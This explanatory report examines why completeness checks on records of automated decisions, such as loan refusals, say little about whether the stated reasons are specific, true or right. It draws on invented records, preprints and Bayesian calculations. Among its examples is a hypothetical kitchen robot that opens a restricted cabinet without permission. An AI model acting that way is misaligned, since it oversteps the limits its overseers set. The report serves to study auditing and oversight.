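# Completeness and substantive quality in audit records of automated decisions

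## What a decision record is and four questions to ask of it

An automated decision is a decision that somebody makes about a person or an organisation with the help of software. For example, a bank might refuse a loan because a scoring model returned a low number, or a benefits office might stop a payment after a program found a mismatch between two databases. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) includes both decisions that software produces itself and decisions for which a human relies, wholly or partly, on information from software. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies its stricter rules only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. The broader definition works better for studying records, because many decisions carry the name of a human reviewer who did little more than click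 "confirm".

Organisations that automate decisions usually keep a record of each one. A decision record typically has entries for the data used, the rule applied, the reason, the reviewer and the route of appeal. Each required entry is a component of the record, and a completeness check, usually run by software, tests that no component is missing or blank. This check takes a fraction of a second. Judging whether the reason is specific, true or good takes much longer, and an organisation can easily assume that a record has passed this second test when it has only passed the first.

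### Who writes the record and who reads it

The organisation that makes the decision normally writes the record too, and its software often fills in most of the fields. Cobbe and colleagues distinguish between the managers who commission such a system and set its purpose, the developers who build it, and the users who run it to reach a decision. Any of them may have to answer for part of the result.

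Mark Bovens, a scholar of public accountability, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor who owes an account and a forum that can question the actor and impose consequences. Courts, regulators, auditors, professional peers, elected politicians and the people affected can all be forums, and they want different things from the same decision record. A person who was denied a loan wants to know why, and what she could dispute. An internal auditor wants to know whether the staff and the system followed the lender's policy. A regulator wants to know whether the lender complied with financial law, and a court may have to decide who is liable for harm.

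Cobbe and colleagues advise against trying to serve every reader by recording everything, because a mass of material can hide what matters and it creates privacy risks for the people the decisions concern. They ask for information that is relevant to the likely reader, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. *Documentation*, guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly tells organisations to document both the process behind a system and the explanation of each outcome, in terms that people with varying technical knowledge can follow. The same page opens with a checklist of four boxes, and an organisation can tick one of them, "We have documented what we are required to do under the GDPR", without anybody having read the documentation.

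### Logs and decision records

Most systems already produce an event log. A draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2025) defines a log as an object for storing "information on AI system events" and lists what should trigger an entry: software errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, drift in the model's behaviour, and interventions by human overseers. In an invented example, the log for a loan application shows that the application arrived at 14:02:11, the system fetched a credit file one second later, version 7 of the model returned a score of 512, and a refusal letter went out at 14:02:14. An investigator could use these entries to reconstruct the sequence of events, but not to learn why a score of 512 led to refusal or which policy applied.

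A decision record is supposed to show why a decision was made. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher in Germany, observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often record which rule somebody applied, to which material, on whose authority and with what limits.

Brandes reserves the term "decision record" for matters that were unsettled, meaning that neither looking at the object nor mechanically applying an agreed rule would have decided them. If nothing was unsettled, he argues, an event log is enough. He counts a fixed rule for flagging changes in a clinical-trial registry as unsettled because people can dispute the choice of rule and because its exception calls for judgment. A loan refusal under a fixed affordability limit qualifies on the same grounds, even though arithmetic determines the result.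 The applicant may contest how the lender counted her income or whether the limit fits her kind of loan.

The log still matters as much as the decision record. Cobbe and colleagues insist that records must capture what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the written workflow. A log that the system writes as it runs is often the best evidence of what happened, so an auditor who doubts a decision record will want to check it against the log.

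The main European duty in this area is Article 12 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires high-risk systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, point out that the article does not specify which records would settle any particular claim about a system. The duty does not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the dates. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, names credit scoring among those uses, so the December 2027 date applies to a lender's scoring system. Zhao and colleagues give 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in the regulated products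 covered by Annex I.

The standards meant to supply the technical detail are also unfinished. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, had reached final draft by June 2026, and an undated catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* also lists it as a final draft. The European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and the catalogue page for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The EU has not yet harmonised it, so following the draft gives a company no legal presumption that it has met Article 12.

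Both drafts are organized around events. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1, lists events relevant to hazardous situations, substantial modifications and monitoring after sale. It has a heading for the people involved in review, but only in the part on remote biometric identification. Neither contents list has a heading for the reason behind an individual decision. A lender could probably follow both standards closely and still have no decision records, though other laws impose duties to give reasons.

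### Two meanings of "complete"

When a software vendor reports that a lender's records are complete, the vendor usually means that every record has all its components. An auditor may take "complete" to mean that every decision has a record, a property called coverage in this report. Suppose a lender refused 1,000 applications last month and holds records for 940 of them, each with every field filled. The completeness check returns 100%, although 60 refusals have no record.

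Financial auditors have long distinguished between whether recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded. Their international standard ISA 315, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, calls the first "occurrence" and the second "completeness". Zhao and colleagues add that in software logs, digital signatures and hash chains, which make later tampering visible, protect only the entries that exist. They do not prevent or detect a missing entry, and no field in the surviving entries will reveal it.

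Designers can try to build coverage into the system. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a proposed format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, sets the rule "no durable state change without a record", under which the system may not store a memory or clear a plan until a record exists. A lender could likewise block each refusal letter until the decision has a record. The rule works only as well as it is enforced, and Chang and Chang leave a full evaluation to future work, so someone still has to compare the records with an outside count, such as the number of letters sent.

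### Four records of a refused loan

In this invented example, a lender refuses four loan applications and records each refusal in the same eight fields: the decision, its date, the system or person that decided, the data used, the rule applied, the reason, the reviewer and the route of appeal. Every field is filled in all four records.

In record A the reason is that the applicant "does not meet our lending criteria".

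The reason in record B is that repayments of €989 a month would take 46% of a verified monthly income of €2,150, which is above the 40% limit in policy 3.2. The figures are right, the policy applies, and the lender refused for that reason.

Record C reads like record B and gives the same percentage, but the applicant's postcode caused the refusal. The affordability calculation played no part in it.

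Record D contains the same calculation and the same 40% limit, and it accurately describes what the system did. But the lender's policy allows repayments of up to 50% of income for this type of loan.

All four records pass a completeness check, and only B is sound. A, C and D each fail on a different question.

| Record | Filled and consistent? (conformance) | Specific enough to use? (adequacy) | True account of the decision? (fidelity) | Right decision? (merits) |
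|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stock phrase | Yes | No | Too vague to test | Cannot tell |
| B: 46% against a 40% limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: reads like B, postcode decided | Yes | Yes | No | Cannot tell |
| D: 40% limit on a 50% loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### Conformance, adequacy, fidelity and merits

The four names and the way of separating them come from Brandes's preprint. His test records are synthetic, and he wrote them, their format and the checks himself. That would be a serious weakness in an estimate of how often real records go wrong. It matters much less for the separation, because one constructed record that is well formed and false proves that such a record can exist.

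Conformance is what general-purpose software can decide from the record alone. It includes the completeness check and comparisons between fields. For example, software can check that the evidence a rule calls for appears in the list of data used, and that no evidence is dated later than the decision. A study in which Brandes planted defects in records gives an idea of how much each kind of check catches. None of these conformance checks requires understanding what the rule means. A programmer could write a special check for policy 3.2 that looks up the limit for each loan type, and it would catch record D. But the lender would need another check for each further rule, and many reasons for refusal cannot be expressed as a percentage.

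Substantive quality is the general name for everything that a completeness check leaves open, and it has three parts.

Record A is not adequate. Brandes calls a record adequate if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things: explain the decision, see the limits of what it establishes, repeat it, and challenge it. Record B makes all four possible. The applicant can see why the lender refused her, and that the refusal concerns this loan at this income, not her honesty. She can redo the division, and if the lender missed part of her income, she knows what to dispute. Record A gives her a route of appeal but nothing specific to dispute.

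Some decisions rest on judgment and cannot be repeated by calculation. For these, Brandes accepts a plain statement of what cannot be repeated and why, reasoning that a reader who knows a person used judgment is better informed than one who assumes a formula was used. A record's adequacy has to be judged for a particular reader, because not every reader can open "the items it cites". An auditor can open policy 3.2, but an applicant to whom the lender will not show the policy has a weaker record, even if the text is identical.

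Record C lacks fidelity, which requires a record to be true about how the decision was made. Its figures may well be correct, and the applicant may really have been over the limit, but the system would have refused her at 30% too. If she pays off a debt and applies again, as the stated reason would lead her to do, she will be refused again without knowing why.

A reader cannot tell record C from record B, because their texts match. Brandes built a similar case from a decision about a label in a dataset. In the true record, the annotators had split two to one and a model's suggested label sided with the minority. In the false version, he rewrote the disagreement as unanimous agreement. The false record differs from the true one in 15 values, yet it passes all four of his checks and seems adequate to a reader. Any procedure that uses only the record must return the same answer for a true record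 and a false one of the same form. Brandes credits Zhao and colleagues with proving the corresponding point for claims about AI agents. An internal check can sometimes expose a falsehood, because a record that contradicts itself shows that something is wrong, but it can never confirm that a record is true. To confirm that, an auditor needs an independent record, meaning evidence about the same decision from a party or system that the decider does not control, such as the annotation platform's own log in the labelling case.

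Fidelity also covers timing, because the record should give the reasons the decider acted on at the time. A record written weeks later may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

Records A and C both contain a hollow justification, a stated reason that fills its field without explaining the decision. The reason in A is so general that it would fit any refusal by the lender. The reason in C is precise, but nobody acted on it.

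The merits question is whether the decision was right, and record D fails it. At a 50% limit, the applicant could carry repayments of up to €1,075 a month, so €989 is within the limit and the stated ground for refusing her does not hold. Brandes's registry case is similar. The rule there flags a change to a trial's main outcome measure if the change came after enrolment began. The system read a start date later than the change but flagged the change anyway, without comparing the two dates. That record also passes every check, but a reader who applies the rule to the listed evidence gets a different answer from the one recorded.

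He calls a record "sufficient" when it is adequate and true, whether or not the decision was right. By that measure, D is a good record of a bad decision. This is a sensible way to judge a record, because the applicant in D can find the mistake and prove it from the lender's own file, whereas the applicant in C has been given a reason that will mislead any appeal. The merits of a decision also depend on the lender's policy, not only on whether it was applied correctly, and even a flawless record of one refusal will not show whether 40% is a fair ceiling.

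### Older ideas behind the separation

Courts that review public bodies have long used part of this scheme. English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, is mostly concerned with whether the process that led to an outcome was correct, rather than whether the outcome was right. From this they developed reviewability, the idea that an organisation should design its decision-making so that others can examine it afterwards. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and ask what a later reviewer will need at each stage. For decision-making, this includes the model's inputs and outputs, what the human user saw on the screen, what that user did, and the system version in use.

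A reviewer can use such material to identify a case like record C without understanding the model's inner workings. English law requires a decision-maker to consider all relevant information and no irrelevant information, and a reviewer can test this by checking which factors the designers chose and which data went in. A postcode among the inputs would be a reason to ask further questions, though it would not by itself prove that the postcode affected the decision. Cobbe and colleagues left the format of the records to future guidance. Brandes proposes a format for one class of record.

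The other older idea is the difference between an explanation and a justification. Brandes takes it from Henin and Le Métayer, who argued that explaining an algorithmic decision is not enough to make it legitimate, and from later work by Tajouri and colleagues. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. In a sound record such as B, one sentence is both. In case C, "the model gave heavy weight to the postcode" would be a true explanation but a poor justification. The lender instead wrote the sentence about 46% of income, which is a respectable justification but does not explain why this applicant was turned away.

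## What a completeness check tests and what it misses

The simplest completeness check only tests whether the names of the required fields are present. Stronger versions also test what the fields contain and whether they agree with one another. Of the lender's four invented refusals, A uses a stock phrase, B is sound, C gives a false reason, and D has the wrong limit. All four pass every version of the check if the lender requires only its eight fields.

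### From field names to agreement between fields

The weakest test checks whether the required fields exist. The program looks for eight field names, finds them in all four records, and would reject a record with no field called "reason". Paper checklists often stop at this level. New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, offers firms that use AI a *Recordkeeping checklist* with a box for "mechanisms for human control and oversight", which a firm can tick whether its mechanisms are good or useless.

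The program then tests whether each value has the right type. The date has to be a date, the data used has to be a list, and the reason has to be text. This test would reject a record with "pending" in the date field. Record A passes, because "does not meet our lending criteria" is text, just like the sentence about 46% of income.

A field can exist, have the right type and still contain nothing, since empty text counts as text. So the program also needs a definition of blank. Brandes treats a null value, a string of spaces, an empty list and a list of empty items as blank. A program that tests only for null will accept a single space. The phrase in record A has 34 characters, so it passes under either definition.

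Some fields matter only for one kind of decision. Brandes puts these in a domain profile, and each of his five profiles requires seven or eight extra fields. A lender could write a profile for affordability refusals that requires the monthly repayment, the verified income and the limit as separate numbers. Record A would then fail if the lender had refused on affordability, and somebody would have to add the figures. Records C and D would meet this requirement because they already contain them.

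The strongest general step compares fields with each other. Brandes tests nine relations:

- Each item of evidence has its own identifier.
- The evidence list includes every input that the record names as required by the rule.
- It also includes every input that the record names as needed to repeat the decision.
- The issuer of the decision is the authority named in the record.
- No evidence is dated after the decision.
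- The original claim is not dated after the decision either.
- The resulting status does not end before it begins.
- The record dates from no earlier than the decision and no more than a set interval after it, 24 hours by default.
- The record does not name itself as the one it replaces.

A lender could add a check that €989 is 46% of €2,150 and that 46% is above 40%. Records B, C and D would all pass, because they contain the same numbers. Record A would also pass if the check skipped records without numbers to compare. Backdating can defeat the time limit, because the creation date is just another entry in the record. If a clerk writes the record three months late and backdates it, the record will still pass.

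American mortgage lenders already face a layered check of this sort on their register of loans and applications. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *2021 Edit Specifications*, a lender cannot submit the register until it has corrected every syntax error and every invalid value, such as a contact telephone number that does not fit the pattern 999-999-9999. This format rule does not test whether anyone can be reached at the number. Further "quality" checks cover individual entries and combinations of fields. In its filing guide for 2026, the CFPB still tells institutions to run the listed checks before they file.

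### Why a schema cannot compare most fields

Programmers often write the tests for existence and type in a schema language, which describes what a valid document looks like. Brandes used JSON Schema, a schema language for the common JSON data format, but had to write separate Python code for most of the nine relations.

The reason is that most keywords in JSON Schema are context-free, as the draft specification *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026) explains. A rule about one field does not depend on the contents of another, and the validator applies each rule separately to each place in the document. This keeps validation fast and simple, because the validator does not have to store one field while it reads the next. A schema can require the "issued by" field to contain text, or even the words "Credit Department", but the standard keywords provide no general way to require that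 it match the name in the "authority" field, or to compare two dates.

A completeness check may not even test the format of a date. Dusseault and colleagues intend the format keyword mainly as an annotation, which a validator may enforce but need not. Unless someone turns on enforcement, as Brandes did, a validator can accept "last Tuesday" in a field that the schema describes as a date.

JSON Schema does have keywords for conditional rules, so a lender could require a reviewer's name whenever the decision is "refused". *A Vocabulary for Accessing Data Stored in JSON* (2023), an add-on from json-everything, lets a schema refer to values elsewhere in the document and to external data. But the lender would need software that supports the add-on, and many programmers would find it simpler to compare the values in ordinary code.

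Comparing fields would not expose the problem in record D, because the 50% limit appears only in the lender's policy. The draft specification allows a validator's verdict to depend only on the schema and the document, so the validator cannot check the record against policy 3.2. Dusseault and colleagues allow for a separate program that consults outside sources, but leave it out of their specification.

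### Which fields to require

A completeness check can only find missing items that are on its list, so someone has to decide what the list should include. Brandes derives ten questions from the four uses of an adequate record: explaining the decision, seeing its limits, repeating it and challenging it. The answers in the last column are invented.

| Question | Uses that need it | Possible answer for the refused loan |
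|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim, and who? | Explain, repeat, challenge | The applicant claimed that she could afford this loan |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | Explain, see limits | It was open to dispute which of her income counts |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, repeat, challenge | Three payslips and a credit file |
| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | The lender's affordability system |
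| 5. Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, repeat, challenge | Policy 3.2 sets a 40% limit, and repayments would take 46% |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Refusal of this application only |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | See limits | That she is dishonest, or could not carry a smaller loan |
| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | See limits, challenge | Her income and the 40% limit |
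| 9. Can a reader repeat the decision, and which parts not? | Repeat | Yes, by dividing €989 by €2,150 |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | A wrong income figure or wrong rule, to the complaints office |

Brandes defends each of the ten questions with a removal test. He imagines a record that answers all but one of them and asks which of the four uses a reader can no longer perform. The question stays on the list if at least one use fails. Without an answer to question 8, for example, an applicant whose pay has since risen cannot tell that the reason for refusing her no longer applies. If question 7 is unanswered, another lender might read the refusal as a finding about her character. Questions 7, 9 and 10 each serve only one use, so they are the easiest to leave off a form.

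The lender's eight fields do not cover questions 2, 7, 8 and 9. The check treats records A and B alike, even though a reader can work out most of these answers from the stated reason in record B but not from record A.

Brandes wrote his list of ten questions with his existing record format in mind, so the good fit between the two is not evidence for either. He does not claim the list is the only way to divide up the subject. The removal test supports the claim that each question is necessary, but it does not prove that the ten together are enough.

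### What planted defects show

Brandes used mutation analysis, a standard software-testing method, to illustrate what each kind of check can detect. The tester plants known defects and counts how many the test finds. He began with three synthetic records, which covered the disputed dataset label, the change in a clinical-trial registry, and the release of an image for a publicity campaign, with restrictions because the licence covers the campaign's web page but not paid social media. From these he made 164 variants, each with a single defect.

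His format, the Disposition Record Kernel, has 17 required top-level properties. He deleted each one in turn from three records, which gave 51 variants. In another 60 variants he emptied one of the fields that answer the ten questions. In 23 he deleted a field that the domain profile requires. In the last 30 he broke a relation between fields, for example by dating the record ninety days after the decision or by having the rule cite evidence that the record does not list. He then ran four checks on every variant.

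| Planted defect | Variants | Rejected by schema | Rejected by profile check | Rejected by content check | Rejected by relation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required property deleted | 51 | 51 | 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Answer emptied | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 6 |
| Profile field deleted | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation between fields broken | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Schema validation, the only check that version 0.1 of the format implemented, caught every deleted property but missed all 113 of the other variants. The schema did not require usable content for the route of appeal, the scope of the decision or the link between a rule and its evidence, all of which help distinguish a decision record from a log entry.

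Brandes warns against reading the table as a measurement, because he designed both the checks and the defects. He built the last three groups of defects to stay valid under the schema, and he chose how many variants to put in each group. Across all the groups, schema validation has a detection rate of 51 in 164, but he could have given it almost any rate by planting more defects of one kind. The perfect score of the four checks combined also doesn't show how they would do on real records, whose defects he has not sampled.

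In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) used synthetic tests to check the order of events and the integrity of records in a proposed protocol for accountants who work with a language model. They state that these tests do not show that accountants reason better under the protocol, and that an auditable process can still produce poor judgments.

### Records that pass and should not

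The results in Brandes's study that do carry weight are the individual bad records that passed.

Brandes made the emptiest record the schema would accept by replacing every value with the minimum allowed. All 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank, as were 25 of the record's 36 text values. Only identifiers, dates and terms from fixed vocabularies remained. The record had no claim, rule, rationale, scope or route of challenge, although it marked the decision as one that a reader could repeat. The schema accepted it, but the profile and content checks rejected it. Brandes notes that a stricter schema could catch most of what the content check catches. However, a schema that requires at least one character would still accept a full stop.

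The five example records he had distributed with his format passed all four checks, which is more troubling because nobody had built them to evade the checks. When he read them, he found that they came from a template. All eight text values in the section on challenging a decision were identical across five unrelated domains, so a dispute about a dataset label had the same generic route as a dispute about admitting a piece of software. A program that checks one record at a time cannot detect this repetition.

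Two other faults in those examples went undetected because the records lacked information needed for a comparison. The trial example applied a rule that depends on when enrolment began, but listed no evidence of that date. The relation check did not flag this because it compares the evidence list only with the inputs that the record itself names as required. The image example described a six-month term but gave no end date. The date check applies only where a record gives an end date, so omitting the date avoided a check that a wrong date might have failed. Anyone who read the rule or the description could have seen the omission in each case.

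Brandes's two remaining examples correspond to the lender's records C and D. In the false account of the labelling decision, he changed a two-to-one split to a unanimous vote and removed the statement of remaining uncertainty. He changed every mention of the disagreement, so no two fields conflicted, and the issuer, dates and evidence identifiers still matched.

The record that misapplies the registry rule differs from the correct record in only five values. A reader can see from its description of the method that the system skipped the date comparison the rule depends on. All four checks passed the record because none of them applies the rule. Without a special check for that rule, a reader has to work out the result again from the stated rule and the listed evidence.

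Chang and Chang acknowledge the same limit in their TRACE format for AI agents. Software can use the entries in a TRACE record as gates, conditions that must hold before an agent acts. In their invented example of a flood rescue, a forecasting model gives a boat trip through a channel a predicted success of 0.92. The record also contains a score of 0.82 for how far the situation lies outside what the model can reliably predict. This exceeds the permitted threshold, so the system holds the boat back and sends a drone, which finds debris in the channel. The gate depended on the score entered by the software that wrote the record, and a low score would have let the boat go.

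"Gates verify field consistency, not field truth," Chang and Chang write, and add that invented evidence can pass every gate. To make fabrication easier to trace, they include fields for where each entry came from and how credible its source is. They also propose removing the decisive evidence from a case to see whether the verdict changes. These measures help an investigator, but a dishonest writer can also falsify the entries about sources, since they are part of the same record.

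### When a language model fills in the fields

Structural checks are even less useful when a language model writes the record. Many systems now offer a mode that forces the model's output to fit a schema, with the required fields and types. Validating that output afterwards mostly confirms that the mode was on.

Studies of structured output from language models find that it often has a valid structure but the wrong content. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that turn customers' requests into structured orders. With the schema enforced, the small model Gemma-2-2B produced valid output every time but got the meaning right in only 2.0% of cases. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, also produced valid output every time and got the meaning right in 81.3% of cases, slightly below the 83.0% it reached with written instructions alone.

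Output that fits a schema can contain wrong values in other tasks as well. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models whose output fitted the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of individual values wrong. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for extracting information from web pages, human annotators checked 100 drafts a model had written under an enforced schema. They edited 77 of the drafts and changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%).

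These rates should not be applied to decision records, because the three studies tested ordering and data extraction, where someone can look up the right answer, and none asked a model to explain a refusal. A lender can still conclude that if its software cannot produce a record without a reason, the presence of a reason in every record is no evidence that the reasons are good.

### The case for checking completeness first

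The check is still useful. It takes very little time per record, so an organisation can run it on every decision, whereas human readers usually have time only for a sample. It is also repeatable. The draft JSON Schema specification requires every validator to return the same result for equivalent documents, but two auditors who read the same reason may well disagree about it.

The check also finds missing information that a careful reader cannot recover. If a record does not identify the rule, a reader can only guess at it, and if it omits the route of appeal, the applicant may not know where to object. The removal test shows that each missing answer makes the record unusable for at least one purpose. Sometimes the gap is also a sign of what went wrong. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed set of tests for robots, gives the example of a kitchen robot that opens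 a restricted cabinet without permission. The robot's audit trail scores 0.6 for completeness instead of 1.0 because the link to a decision authorising the action is missing.

The check is more useful because a program can run it while the person who made the decision still remembers why. Under TRACE, the system rejects an invalid record and returns a list of the requirements the record violates. Chang and Chang also require any software that uses the records to "fail closed", meaning it withholds an action when the record for that action is incomplete or unreadable. A lender that applied this requirement would not send a refusal letter until somebody had supplied the missing rule or reason.

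A failed check still needs human review, because the fault may lie in the format. Brandes converted an illustrative content-restriction notice, of the kind online platforms must file under the EU's Digital Services Act, into his own format. Nobody had written the record late, but it failed the timing test, partly because the original schema records only a date, which he had to read as midnight.

Failing a completeness check is therefore more conclusive than passing one. A record with no reason breaks the lender's own rules, so an auditor can send it back without further evidence. When a record passes, an auditor still has to read the reason and judge whether it is adequate. It makes sense for the lender with 1,000 refusals a month to run the check on all of them before the letters go out, return the failures to the staff responsible, and save the auditors' time for the reasons in the rest.

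## Why a full checklist is weak evidence of good reasoning

Passing a completeness check supports only the first of three inferences a manager may draw from it: that the record contains a reason, that somebody therefore thought about the case, and that the decision is therefore probably well founded. Even then, the "reason" may be a single full stop. The second inference fails for record A, because a template can insert "does not meet our lending criteria" without anyone looking at the application. The third fails for record D, where the lender did the calculation but used the wrong limit.

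A complete record may still be some evidence of good reasoning. Staff who think carefully about applications may also fill in forms carefully, in which case complete records would be sound more often than incomplete ones. How strong this evidence is depends on how often poorly reasoned records are also complete, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

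### How far a pass moves the odds

In this calculation, a record is hollow if its stated reason is a hollow justification, as in A and C, and sound if the reason is specific and true, as in B. The calculation does not deal with the merits, so it leaves out cases like D.

The odds that a record is sound are the number of sound records for each hollow one. If 60% of a lender's records are sound, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule then says:

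odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | hollow)

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sound record passes, P(pass | sound), divided by the probability that a hollow one does, P(pass | hollow). A pass multiplies the odds that a record is sound by this ratio. Suppose that 98% of sound records pass the completeness check, and so do 95% of hollow ones. The ratio is about 1.03, so a pass raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.55, and the probability that the record is sound from 60% to about 61%.

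Applied to 1,000 records, the same calculation gives 600 sound records, of which 588 pass, and 400 hollow records, of which 380 pass. A record picked from the 968 that pass therefore has a 61% chance of being sound. Only 32 records fail, and 12 of them are sound, so a failure lowers the probability from 60% to about 38%. An auditor learns much more from a failure than from a pass, but failures are rare, and more than a third of the failed records are sound apart from a missing entry.

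Now suppose the lender has a second test, in which a trained reader asks whether the stated reason would fit any other applicant equally well and compares that reason with the system's log. Sound records pass this test 90% of the time, and hollow ones pass 20% of the time.

| Invented test | Sound records that pass | Hollow records that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability sound after a pass | Probability sound after a failure |
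|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 98% | 95% | 1.03 | 61% | 38% |
| Trained reader with the log | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% | 16% |

A pass from the reader is far better evidence that a record is sound than a pass from the software, even though the reader wrongly rejects five times as many sound records. When a vendor advertises that 98% of sound records pass, the buyer also needs to know what percentage of unsound records pass, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates.

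The chance that a passing record is sound also depends on how many records are sound to begin with. If only 10% of the lender's records were sound, a record that passed the completeness check would still have about a 10% chance of being sound, and even one that the reader passed would have only a 33% chance.

After the first tick on an eight-field checklist, the other seven usually add next to nothing as evidence, because the same template usually fills all eight fields. If the first tick comes from a template, the rest are almost certain to follow. Even if hollow records failed on each field independently, eight ticks with a likelihood ratio of 1.03 each would raise the probability of good reasoning only from 60% to about 66%.

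These pass rates are invented, and a lender would have to estimate its own by having people read a sample. One small set of real records suggests that the share of hollow reasons can be high. Brandes examined 25 notices, each from a different online platform, in the EU's public database of content restrictions. The database's format has a field for explaining why the content broke the stated rule. In 18 notices, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, and under a stricter reading the number was 24. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the exact counts are uncertain. The database had accepted all 25 notices, so acceptance could not help a reader find the few that contained an explanation.

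### Why the ratio falls when passing is rewarded

If the lender sends back the 32 records that failed, and staff fill the blanks with a missing date or a stock phrase, all 1,000 records pass, but the number of sound records is still 600. Sound and unsound records now both pass 100% of the time, so the ratio of their pass rates is one, and a pass leaves the probability that a record is sound unchanged at 60%.

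Neither probability in the formula can go above 100%, so anything that pushes all records towards passing also pushes the ratio towards one. If a lender blocks each refusal letter until the record is complete, as the previous section recommended, it can no longer treat completeness as a sign that the staff were careful.

Sending records back may improve some of them. A clerk who has to supply a missing reason may go back to the file and find the true one, and then more than 600 records would be sound. The lender couldn't learn this from the checklist, though, because good and bad corrections both pass it.

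Better tests can also lose their value. Suppose staff discover that the trained reader likes to see a percentage and a policy number, and begin to add both to hollow reasons. If hollow records now pass 60% of the time instead of 20%, the ratio drops from 4.5 to 1.5, and a pass raises the probability of good reasoning from 60% to only 69%, instead of 87%. This happens faster when passing the test takes less effort than doing the reasoning, as is nearly always the case when the test is whether a field has been filled in.

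### The container fallacy

The same mistake occurs with whole systems of evidence. Solozobov (2026), an independent researcher, calls it the "container fallacy" in the preprint *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*. A container is any store of evidence, such as a log, a signed permission or a graph that traces where data came from. People commit the fallacy when they conclude that an auditor could use a container to answer her question just because the container exists.

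Solozobov gives the example of a firewall that controls which tools an AI agent may call. Its log shows that the firewall permitted a call. If the call then destroyed data, a reader may assume the log covers the destruction, although the firewall recorded nothing about what happened in the target system. Solozobov thinks the fallacy is persuasive because a container that leaves one question open usually provides a good answer to a closely related one.

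His remedy is to judge sufficiency for one question and one property at a time. He treats it as a relation between the question an outsider is entitled to ask, the property of the decision that the question concerns, and the evidence that survives. A log may be sufficient to show which agent acted but not who authorised the action, so there is no general answer to whether the log is sufficient.

Solozobov then compared the two ways of judging on 140 synthetic scenarios, 120 involving AI agents and 20 involving a conventional rule-based system. Under the crude rule, evidence counted as sufficient whenever the container was present and well formed, so the rule scored 100%. His own program sorted each property as fully recoverable, partly recoverable or not recoverable.

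| Container | Property tested | Scenarios in which the property was fully recoverable | Overclaim by the crude rule, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent execution record | Who acted, and on whose authority | 19.3% | 80.7 |
| Workflow provenance graph | Which policy applied | 72.9% | 27.1 |
| Lifecycle audit trail | The action taken | 76.4% | 23.6 |
| Signed delegation token | The action taken | 76.4% | 23.6 |
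| Statistical signal in the final text | The state of affairs afterwards | 54.3% | 45.7 |
| Tool-firewall log | The state of affairs afterwards | 54.3% | 45.7 |

The largest gap is partly due to strict scoring. In another 52.1% of scenarios, the program could partly recover who had acted and on whose authority, but the table counts those as failures. Solozobov also tested each container on a property that its designers do not claim to cover. The figures therefore show what happens when a reader expects a container to do more than it was designed for, and they don't measure how well it does its intended job.

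He acknowledges a more serious weakness. He wrote the theory of how evidence breaks down, the generator that produced the scenarios and the program that sorted the results, so they agree "by construction". No independent reviewer checked the program's output. He describes the exercise as a test of whether the method can run and warns against quoting the percentages as estimates of how often real evidence falls short.

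A month later, Solozobov (2026) published *DEMM-Bench*, a test collection built for this comparison. It contains one intact and seven damaged versions of each of eight kinds of evidence, 64 cases in all. To damage the evidence, he removed the policy records, for example, or made the records disagree about who had acted. He labeled the evidence sufficient in eight cases and insufficient in 56.

One crude rule accepts any case containing something that validates against a schema. It accepted all eight sufficient cases and 48 of the 56 insufficient ones, including every case with the policy removed. The likelihood ratio is 1.17, so a pass raises the probability that the evidence is sufficient from 12.5% to 14.3%. A rule that accepts cases with a signed ledger or similar record did a little better. Of the 40 cases it accepted, eight (20%) were sufficient.

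A third rule is a checklist, and its success is awkward for this section's argument. It requires a model card or similar document, an audit trail, a provenance graph and a compliance package, and it accepted all eight sufficient cases and no others. But Solozobov produced the bad cases by deleting records or making them contradict each other, and he included none in which every document was present but filled with empty phrases. The result supports using checklists to find missing evidence. Solozobov warns elsewhere of "baseline-padding", where an organisation installs several containers for show and claims that together they must be sufficient.

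### What happens when ticks become a score

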